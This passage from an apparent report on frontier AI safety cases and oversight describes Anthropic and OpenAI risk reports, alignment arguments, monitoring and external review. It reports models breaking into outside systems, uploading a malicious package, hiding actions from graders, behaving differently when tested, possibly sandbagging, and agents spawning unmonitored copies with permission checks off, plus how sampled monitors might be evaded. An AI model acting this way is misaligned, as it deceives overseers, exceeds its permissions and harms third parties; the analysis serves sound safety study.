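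In April, Anthropic gave less weight than before to the comparison with earlier models because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. According to Axios, Model 2 was a smaller improvement, so the comparison is more reliable for that model. Anthropic became less confident in the evidence from deliberately misaligned models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, since nobody had trained those models to misbehave.

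For Claim 4, Anthropic uses weaker versions of the same arguments, because tests can more easily miss behaviour that appears only in particular situations. It adds that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough. Claims 5 and 6 are control arguments. Anthropic expects a harmful model to make several attempts, and expects to notice and respond to at least one. This argument is weaker for pathways where a single success can't be undone, and Anthropic makes a separate case for those.

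The last two claims are less well supported. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which largely means that Anthropic looked carefully and found no other important pathways. Under Claim 8, Anthropic considers the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment low because planting a hidden tendency would be difficult and few people would have a motive. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the security threats covered earlier. A state willing to spend heavily on stealing a model's weights might also want to corrupt a model that its rivals depend on.

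An invented calculation shows how much depends on Claim 1. Suppose the claim has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, unknown pervasive misalignment has a probability of 0.5%, and mitigation would fail 30% of the time. If it is false, the tests may have missed a great deal, so the figures are 5.5% and 90%. Across both cases, the average probability of misalignment is 1% and the average failure rate is 36%. Multiplying the averages gives a risk of 0.36%, but the correct figure is higher:

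0.9 × 0.5% × 30% + 0.1 × 5.5% × 90% ≈ 0.63%

Nearly four fifths of this risk comes from the 10% chance that Claim 1 is false. On these figures, Anthropic would gain more by further testing Claim 1 than by adding another line of support for Claim 3.

Anthropic lists four limitations. The first is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as models grow, models may notice tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Each limitation could weaken several claims at once.

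Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Its willingness to raise the rating is a good sign. But neither rating corresponds to a published probability, so nobody can compare either one with a risk tolerance of, say, 1% a year.

Later evidence mostly weakens Claim 2. In September, Anthropic traced the incidents to two recurring problems: biased reasoning about whether the setting was real, and recklessness in pursuing a task. The most worrying case involved Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic considered these cases more serious than similar behaviour it had described before. They fit its view that models misbehave to finish a task, but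 they also show that models can do considerable harm this way without any hidden long-term aim.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, similarly proposes making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI would like this documentation to be as strong as a safety case. But it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Aircraft engineers can draw on years of flights by similar aircraft, whereas an AI developer may train a substantially different model every few months.

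According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines, the documentation should cover areas including alignment training, the sandbox and real-time monitoring. For alignment training, OpenAI wants people and automated tools to review the training data, and AI agents to find and repair tasks on which a model could score highly by cheating. The training team should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

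A person from another team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. After that, senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the training run. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing all affected training at once if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

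The dissent report is probably the most useful of these steps, because people who have spent months on a model find it hard to see the faults in their own argument. The vetoes are less reassuring, because some of the people who hold them also want the training run to succeed, and the guidelines, as Bu summarises them, set no level of risk that requires a veto. OpenAI has tried to strengthen the incentive for safety by making the leader of a run directly responsible for the safety case and including safety in performance reviews. It was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

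Under the guidelines, researchers should also run experiments after a severe misalignment incident to find out how training produced the behaviour, and OpenAI should publish the findings when the investigation ends. This could improve later safety cases, since a developer that understands how one model went wrong has better grounds for saying the next will not go wrong in the same way.

### Interpretability and formal verification

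Behavioural tests can show what a model did, but often not why. Interpretability could help because it lets researchers examine the model's internal activity directly.

Examining a model's internals has already revealed things that its behaviour and written reasoning did not. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes how Anthropic's tools found internal patterns related to concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was breaking rules. In one training episode, the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from the automated grader but did not mention this in the scratchpad where it wrote its reasoning. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic considered the final model greatly improved, though not completely free of reckless and deceptive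 behaviour.

These findings are strong evidence that interpretability can catch some hidden problems, but they don't show how many it misses. A researcher who finds a pattern associated with concealment has reason to investigate, but one who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place or lacked a tool for that kind of pattern. Campos and colleagues suggest using the share of a network's components that researchers can explain as an indicator, but this share is hard to turn into a probability of harm for the same reason. Even if researchers could explain 95% of the components, the danger might lie in the other 5%.

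Formal verification would, in principle, provide much stronger evidence, because a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. But to prove that Osprey will never harm anyone, the developer would need a mathematical definition of harm, an accurate model of the computers and people that Osprey might affect, and a method for reasoning about a very large neural network. An error in the definition could make a correct proof useless. For example, Osprey might be proven never to delete patient records and still lock doctors out of them.

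Smaller proofs are more realistic. Engineers have already verified important properties of some small operating-system cores, and a developer could try to prove that part of Osprey's sandbox allows no unapproved connections. Such a proof would support a control argument but would not be evidence about Osprey's tendencies. It would hold only if the hardware behaved as assumed and someone configured the sandbox correctly. A configuration error connected Anthropic's test environments to the internet.

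For now, interpretability can contribute to a trustworthiness argument alongside other evidence, and formal verification can strengthen parts of the containment, but neither is sufficient for a whole safety case.

### Whether evidence counts as treatment

It seems odd to list assurance with containment and deployment safeguards as a way of treating risk. A safety case only describes the risk from Osprey, whereas a sandbox lowers that risk as soon as someone switches the sandbox on.

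The official vocabulary partly supports this objection, because it defines treatment as a process to modify risk. Campos and colleagues use a broader definition, from the US standards agency NIST, that includes evaluating countermeasures as well as choosing and applying them. Under that definition, assurance is part of treatment, but so is any other check of whether a safeguard works, so the definition would not make assurance a separate kind of mitigation.

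Evidence lowers risk when it changes what a developer does. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that an assurance process would detect 60% of such cases. If the developer would withhold the model when misalignment is detected, the chance of releasing a dangerously misaligned model falls from 5% to 2%. If the developer would release the model regardless of the result, the chance stays at 5%.

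In August 2026, for example, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, partly to gather more evidence of alignment. The delay reduced the risk for as long as it lasted. Assurance therefore counts as treatment if the developer has committed to act on the result, and otherwise only as assessment.

A developer that finds a problem will usually retrain the model and test it again. Retraining may remove the problem, or it may only teach the model to pass the test. If the developer repeats this cycle often enough, a passing result becomes weaker evidence, because the process favours models that pass for any reason. Keeping some tests out of the cycle reduces this effect.

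### Models that notice they are being tested

Trustworthiness arguments depend on models behaving in tests as they do elsewhere. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that models search for grading scripts during tests and reason about what the grader will reward. The measured rate of test awareness was 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Because the models differ, these figures do not show a steady trend.

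Interventions give more direct evidence that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. Models therefore behave well in ordinary tests partly because they recognise the tests.

Evaluation awareness has since become serious enough to undermine whole assessments. The online essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that Apollo Research found so much of it in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment of the same model in March, and its main concern about the alignment testing was evaluation awareness. Interpretability tools showed that Mythos recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its written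 reasoning.

A clean test result can be much weaker evidence of safety if a misaligned model might recognise the tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerously misaligned, and that its tests would expose a misaligned model 90% of the time if the model did not recognise them. A clean result would then lower the developer's estimate to about 1%. But if there is an 80% chance that a misaligned model would recognise the tests and behave well throughout, the tests would expose it only 18% of the time, and a clean result would lower the estimate only to about 8%.

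Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real work. They can examine records of actual use, although these may reveal a problem only after it has caused harm. They can also use interpretability to look for awareness of being tested that the model does not express, then suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes. Training a model not to mention tests would be a mistake, because it could make this awareness less visible without making it less common. Hobbhahn saw no clear solution that avoided this risk.

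In the cyber incidents, Anthropic's models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and attacked real systems. A model that takes more risks in what it believes is an exercise can be dangerous when it is wrong. Researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it notices a test, but a developer also needs to know how the model behaves when it mistakes reality for a test.

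This objection applies less to control arguments because they do not rely on the model behaving well. But they still depend on knowing how capable the model is, and a model that recognises a capability test could deliberately do badly on it. Greater awareness therefore weakens trustworthiness arguments most, but it also weakens the inability claims on which control arguments partly rest.

### Developers as authors of their own cases

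The company that writes a safety case usually wants to train or release the model, so it has a strong incentive to reach a favourable verdict. It chooses which evidence to include and how to describe the remaining risk. Anthropic's August report also includes a review by its own model, Claude, which is not as independent as an outside human reviewer could be.

Companies in other industries normally write their own safety cases. The operator of a British nuclear plant does so because it knows the plant best, and an independent regulator decides whether to accept the case. AI developers also have knowledge that outsiders lack, so outsiders would probably write a worse case. However, AI developers lack a regulator with the power to reject their safety cases.

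Some of the published arguments have been candid. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he was at first sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it did not have to reveal. His favourable view assumes that the company did not omit the worst information without saying so.

A safety case's structure also lets a reviewer accept the conclusion but reject a step in the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of the reasoning. Such disagreements are useful because an error that is harmless in the safety case for a weak model may be serious in the case for its successor.

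A reviewer also needs access to the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The reviewers could check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic described, but not whether the underlying transcripts supported that description.

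## Monitoring risks and safeguards against the thresholds

A test result describes a model and its safeguards on the day of the test. In March, the developer of Osprey, the hypothetical hacking model, might find that the model is below a danger threshold and that its filters stop 96% of attacks, but both findings could be out of date by June. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to keep measuring how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work for as long as they train or run it.

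### The monitoring cycle

Each round of monitoring has five steps:

1. Measure the risk indicators, such as the share of hacking tasks that Osprey completes.
2. Compare the results with the danger thresholds, after adding a safety margin.
3. Look up the level of control that goes with the highest threshold the model has reached.
4. Measure the controls to find out whether they reach that level now.
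5. Continue if they do. If they don't, strengthen the controls, restrict the model (to fewer users or fewer tools, for example) or stop until the controls are ready.

A developer that skips the fourth step can exceed its own risk limit even if the model doesn't change, because safeguards can weaken or stop working.

Campos and colleagues suggest keeping the results in a risk register that every employee can consult. For each risk, the register lists the person responsible, the level of risk before and after mitigation for the company's riskiest model, the current readings of both kinds of indicator, and a plan with deadlines. It also records which control level each danger level requires, so that nobody has to negotiate this when a threshold is crossed.

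### Training and internal use

A company that tested models only before release would never test those it kept for internal use. For example, Anthropic uses its Model 2 internally and does not plan to sell it. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, the framework's highest level, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

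Anthropic now reviews a model before its own staff start using it widely. According to Mowshowitz, who went through the August risk report section by section, this review is much shorter than a full risk assessment and relies mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. For Model 2, the company began with limited use in places where it had better controls, which is a sensible precaution because actual use provides the best evidence of how a model behaves at work.

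After release, the developer can measure things closer to actual harm, such as the number of real incidents in its usage logs. Campos and colleagues suggest setting some thresholds for this stage in case the original risk model underestimated the risk. For instance, a certain number of serious cyberattacks involving the model could trigger new mitigations even if its test scores had not changed.

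### How often to test

Campos and colleagues tie the frequency of testing to growth in effective compute and to elapsed time. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The growth that matters is relative, because ability tends to rise with each multiplication of compute. Going from 50 units to 100 may add about as much ability as going from 1 to 2.

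Testing at regular time intervals matters because a model can become more useful after training ends. People find better prompts, connect the model to new tools and build scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, keep notes and retry. None of this adds to training compute, so a developer that scheduled tests only by compute would stop testing just when outsiders began to experiment. Campos and colleagues don't specify how much compute or time should pass between tests, only that tests must be frequent enough to keep a model from crossing a threshold unnoticed.

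### Testing as hard as an attacker would

A test score is usually a lower bound on ability, because completing a hacking task shows that Osprey can do it, while failing shows only that Osprey failed with the testers' prompts, tools and budget. Suppose Osprey has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent try. Testers who allow one try will probably record a failure, but a criminal who pays for 20 tries has a 64% chance of at least one success, and one who pays for 100 tries is almost certain to get one.

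Campos and colleagues want tests designed to give an upper bound instead. Testers should put in as much effort as the likely attackers, including giving the model extra computing time for each answer. Matching a state's effort is expensive.

A score can also be too high if the model saw the answers during training. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model writes attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned about such contamination, so it built a new set from 20 severe flaws made public more recently, all in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It ran the tests with the looser restrictions available to vetted security professionals. Astra did much better than its predecessor on the new set, and used two previously unreported flaws.

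When models score near-perfectly on a test, the developer also needs a harder one. For AI research ability, Anthropic introduced CoBench, which measures the share of problems from the company's own history that a model can trace to their cause. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

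### A safety margin in numbers

A model keeps improving between tests. A safety margin allows for this by making the developer act before the measured score reaches the threshold.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a score of 60% on a set of hacking tasks requires security level 3 and safeguards that let through at most 5% of misuse attempts. The developer tests Osprey after every doubling of effective compute or every three months, whichever comes first. In earlier models, a doubling raised the score by at most 6 points, and three months of improvements in tools raised it by at most another 6. The developer also thinks a skilled attacker might get a score 5 points higher than its testers can. The margin is 6 + 6 + 5 = 17 points, so the developer has to act when Osprey scores 43%.

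| Effective compute | Measured score | Score plus margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 31% | 48% | Continue |
| 2× | 37% | 54% | Continue |
| 4× | 44% | 61% | Require the controls for 60% |

At the third test, nobody has seen Osprey complete 60% of the tasks, but it might do so before the fourth. The developer now has to check the controls. Its security team confirms level 3, and testers find that the filters miss 4% of attempts. An engineer then discovers that 3% of attempts would come through a partner's connection that has no filter at all. The share that gets through is:

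3% + 97% × 4% ≈ 6.9%

This is over the limit. The developer could halve the filter's miss rate, which would bring the total to about 4.9%, or it could close the connection until it has a filter. Closing it is safer, because attackers who learn about an unfiltered route will move to it and the 3% will grow.

Testing less often requires a larger margin. If the developer waited for two doublings or six months between tests, the allowance for growth would rise to 24 points and the margin to 29. It would have to act at 31%, so the first test in the table would have triggered the controls. Frequent testing therefore lets a developer delay expensive safeguards without taking more risk. Frequent testing does not help if the safeguards take longer to build than the model takes to reach the threshold.

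A safety margin based on past trends is vulnerable because it assumes progress will be as steady as before. According to Mowshowitz, the Opus models stayed on the trend line in Anthropic's own capabilities index, but the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. A margin based on the trend would have been too small for the models that mattered most. The same uncertainty about the pace of progress led Anthropic to drop its fixed buffer in 2024. OpenAI's rule of acting when it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold serves a similar purpose without a fixed number, although outsiders can't easily tell how much doubt is enough to trigger it.

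### Signals from outside the company

An unchanged model can become more dangerous if, for example, people build better tools around it or criminals use it more. In the earlier worked example, the safeguards were allowed to let through up to 5% of attempts to misuse Osprey. If the number of attempts doubles, that limit falls to about 2.5%, and the existing safeguards may no longer be adequate.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe an espionage campaign in late 2025 in which suspected state-backed attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly 30 organisations. The model carried out most of the operation by itself. By September 2026, criminal groups and politically motivated hackers were running similar campaigns. A risk model written a year earlier that considered only states as the source of such attacks would need revising.

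Outside evidence can also show that a company is measuring the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026 and estimates how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each attack. Anthropic found a more pronounced risk from attackers working faster and more widely at every stage of an operation than from AI that writes exploits, which many commentators focus on. A developer that tested only exploit-writing could miss much of the risk.

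Some misuse goes unnoticed until a company adds a new detection method. Zhang and colleagues describe a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of harm right after it responds. At a 1% false positive rate, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The percentages are useful control indicators, but they measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both the method and the classifier miss.

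Incidents and open-ended red teaming may reveal a kind of risk that the developer had not considered. That risk then needs a new risk model and new thresholds, because comparing more results with the existing thresholds would not help.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI went through most of the cycle publicly in August 2026, after models in one of its evaluations broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly soon restored code execution in a narrower, more secure form, then decided case by case what else could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was part of this response.

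On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion, it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the weights. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer holding back a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

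On 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. In the new system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff in the safety, security and research teams. The staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

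OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. This helps explain why a company might monitor only the work it considers most dangerous, though the Hugging Face incident came from an evaluation.

Many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, restarted its large training run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. By then it had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had built an attack that, when a well-protected browser opened a file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

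The refusal rates covered earlier concern people who misuse the model. OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without being asked to. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI reduced the behaviour behind that incident, but much weaker evidence about behaviour nobody has seen yet, because OpenAI designed the test around a known failure.

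OpenAI decided to continue with restrictions. It gave a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities first, with other vetted defenders to follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. For API customers, a flagged task would stop.

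### Anthropic's contractor filter gap

Anthropic began putting filters against biological weapons on its models in May 2025. It disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges over those eleven months. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

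A setting meant for internal use caused the gap by turning off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. That helps explain how the gap could last so long, since anyone watching for alerts would see none whether the filter was off or had found nothing.

Anthropic also left the vetting of the people who had access through this gap to outside vendors. It conceded that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

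Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. These numbers are small for 133 million exchanges, which is fairly reassuring about what happened. But the review depends on one model's ability to recognise dangerous biology, and it came too late to block anything.

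In August, according to Mowshowitz, the company also revised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, specifies that the change applied to known types of chemical and biological weapon, not novel ones. Anthropic's main worry was that it might have other gaps of the same kind. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that if he heard someone had got past the filters, he would think it quite likely that they had gone around them without a jailbreak.

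The protection a filter provides depends on how well it works and on how much of the traffic passes through it. Anthropic had measured how well its filters worked far more carefully than how much traffic they covered. Testers attack a filter that is running, so Anthropic could have run thousands of hours of accurate tests without learning how much traffic bypassed the filters. The February rating could therefore be wrong even if the models' abilities had not changed and the filters were strong.

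The second is not hard to check. A developer can regularly test every route into the model with a harmless message that the filter should block, and raise an alarm if the model answers. It can also treat a long absence of alerts from a busy platform as a likely sign of a fault. Either check might have found the contractor gap within days.

### Other safeguards with missing coverage

The August report describes more failures of this type. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of Anthropic's training data were misconfigured for several generations of models, and nobody noticed. In another case, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started more agents, which were also unmonitored and had their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found out because the agents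 deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

After retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but those safeguards were not in force in the evaluation.

Companies can't always afford to monitor everything, so they take samples. Anthropic's main monitor for internal coding agents reviews all work from the most common setups that includes extended reasoning. A second, more thorough monitor reviews a quarter of the exchanges in which an agent might take a consequential action. With a 25% sample, a perfect monitor would have a 25% chance of catching a single harmful action and a 94% chance of catching at least one of ten separate harmful actions. Sampling can therefore detect repeated behavior but is poorly suited to catching a one-off disaster. It also works less well if a model can predict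 which actions fall outside the sample, which Anthropic admits may be possible in principle.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can also start to catch less, even if they run everywhere and nobody has changed them. If training rewards or punishes this reasoning, the model may learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. Anthropic tries to hide the reasoning from the system that assigns rewards, but found that it had leaked in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic believes the leak made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor.

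### Companies checking themselves

It makes sense to leave much of this work to developers because they have the models and the logs and can act quickly. OpenAI went from a worrying test result to a partial stop in days, well before any outsider could have repeated the tests. Anthropic published an embarrassing failure that outsiders had little chance of discovering, and raised its earlier rating of the risk.

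Their record of noticing problems is worse. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the July attack before OpenAI said its models were behind it. Anthropic began reviewing its own evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, said it found no sign that the company's own systems would have caught its incidents.

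Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The company did this thorough search only after outsiders had, in effect, prompted it twice.

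Developers also decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses one in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly made good release decisions so far, but he would rather they kept to their thresholds even when a crossing looks unimportant, because agreeing on a response in advance is meant to stop people from rationalising under pressure.

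Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a current example. The company treats AI doubling the pace of progress as an early warning, and judged that this had not yet happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed that the models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, and Anthropic had been using the models in the meantime based on its own assessment.

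## Sharing results and letting outsiders check them

Suppose the developer of Osprey, the hypothetical hacking model, announces that the model is below its danger threshold and that the safeguards are adequate. Outsiders can try the product, but they can't see how Osprey scores without its filters, whether a partner's connection has a filter, or who can reach the servers that hold the weights. Unless the developer shares this information, nobody outside can tell whether the model has crossed a threshold or whether the developer has put the matching control in place. The developer could even move a threshold after a bad result without anyone outside knowing.

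### Who needs to know what

Staff and board members need the most detail, because they can act on it soonest. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted ones with all staff who have regular clearance. A misleading public statement is harder to sustain when hundreds of people can compare it with the internal report. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises that its contracts will not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

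To judge whether a company kept its promises, the public needs the thresholds, the results and an estimate of the remaining risk. The company can give governments details that would be dangerous to publish, and governments may know things about likely attackers that the company does not.

Other developers mainly need warnings about faults their own systems may share. For example, OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face break-in prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own incidents. Developers have a much weaker claim to details of each other's training methods, which could help them build dangerous models sooner.

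### What the documents reveal

| Document | Capabilities | Mitigations | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card, published when a model launches | Test results for that model | The model's safeguards, often with test results | Usually a judgement that the model is safe enough to release |
| Risk report, published every few months | Evidence about a company's public models and some internal ones | Safeguards across the company, and changes since the last report | An overall rating, with reasons |
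| Safety policy or a summary of it | Thresholds, but no results | What the company plans to do | The level it would accept, usually without a number |
| Incident report | What a model did in one real case | Which safeguards failed or were missing | Little, beyond a sign that earlier estimates may have been too low |

A system card can leave out problems with the company rather than the model. Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its contractors' filters in a risk report, where it has to describe how its practices departed from its earlier statements. Incident reports are often the best evidence about safeguards because they describe conditions that nobody set up as a test, but they can cover only the incidents a company notices.

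### Anthropic's procedure for risk reports

Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model, plus any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

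Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of those two kinds. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, not when it first uses the model, so a delay in deciding also delays publication.

Anthropic's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weak arguments and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. The report has to go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after these two officers approve it. Neither body has to approve the report unless it relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

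The policy gives four examples of grounds for redacting the public version: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic says it will keep redactions to a minimum, disclose each one and try to give a brief reason. Because other grounds are possible, and intellectual property could cover almost anything about how the company trains its models, the policy does little by itself to limit what Anthropic can remove. The main check on redactions is an outsider who has read the unredacted version.

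A full external review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

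The first condition depends on Anthropic's own judgement of its model, which METR has already questioned about the early-warning threshold for AI research. A company that underestimates its model could conclude that a review is not compulsory, just when one would be most useful.

The Trust can correct for this. Anthropic changed the policy in April 2026 so that the Trust can request an external review of any risk report and must approve the reviewers. The Trust also receives regular briefings. It can therefore find out whether a report is sound, but the policy does not let it veto an ordinary release.

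In a full review, the reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer assesses the evidence and reasoning, and says whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any conceal the basis for a disagreement.

A different outside party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This check can catch a missed deadline but not a poor decision. Anthropic's own review of its first year under the policy, published in October 2024, found both kinds of problem. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The omission matters more because it could make a model look less dangerous than it was.

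### What METR found in the unredacted reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports more often than the policy requires, and has sometimes agreed with a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The argument relied partly on a survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

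METR accepted the report's conclusion because its own tests supported it and there was no public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

Reviews can also improve the reports. METR (2026) first reviewed an unredacted report, dated 11 February, on the risk of sabotage by the same model. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR published reviews of both versions, along with an account of the differences. Without the first review, readers would see only the corrected argument and could not tell how much the reviewer had changed it.

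Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and, after the companies approved what it could disclose, published a joint report, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR intends to repeat the exercise at regular intervals, independently of product launches, so later rounds could cover models that a company never sells.

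### Assessors inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every use, and testing the model alone cannot reveal those practices.

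In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" for outside evaluators who would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

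Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had started work. The six employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes. The company's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

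OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations working on separate questions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

| Assessor | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
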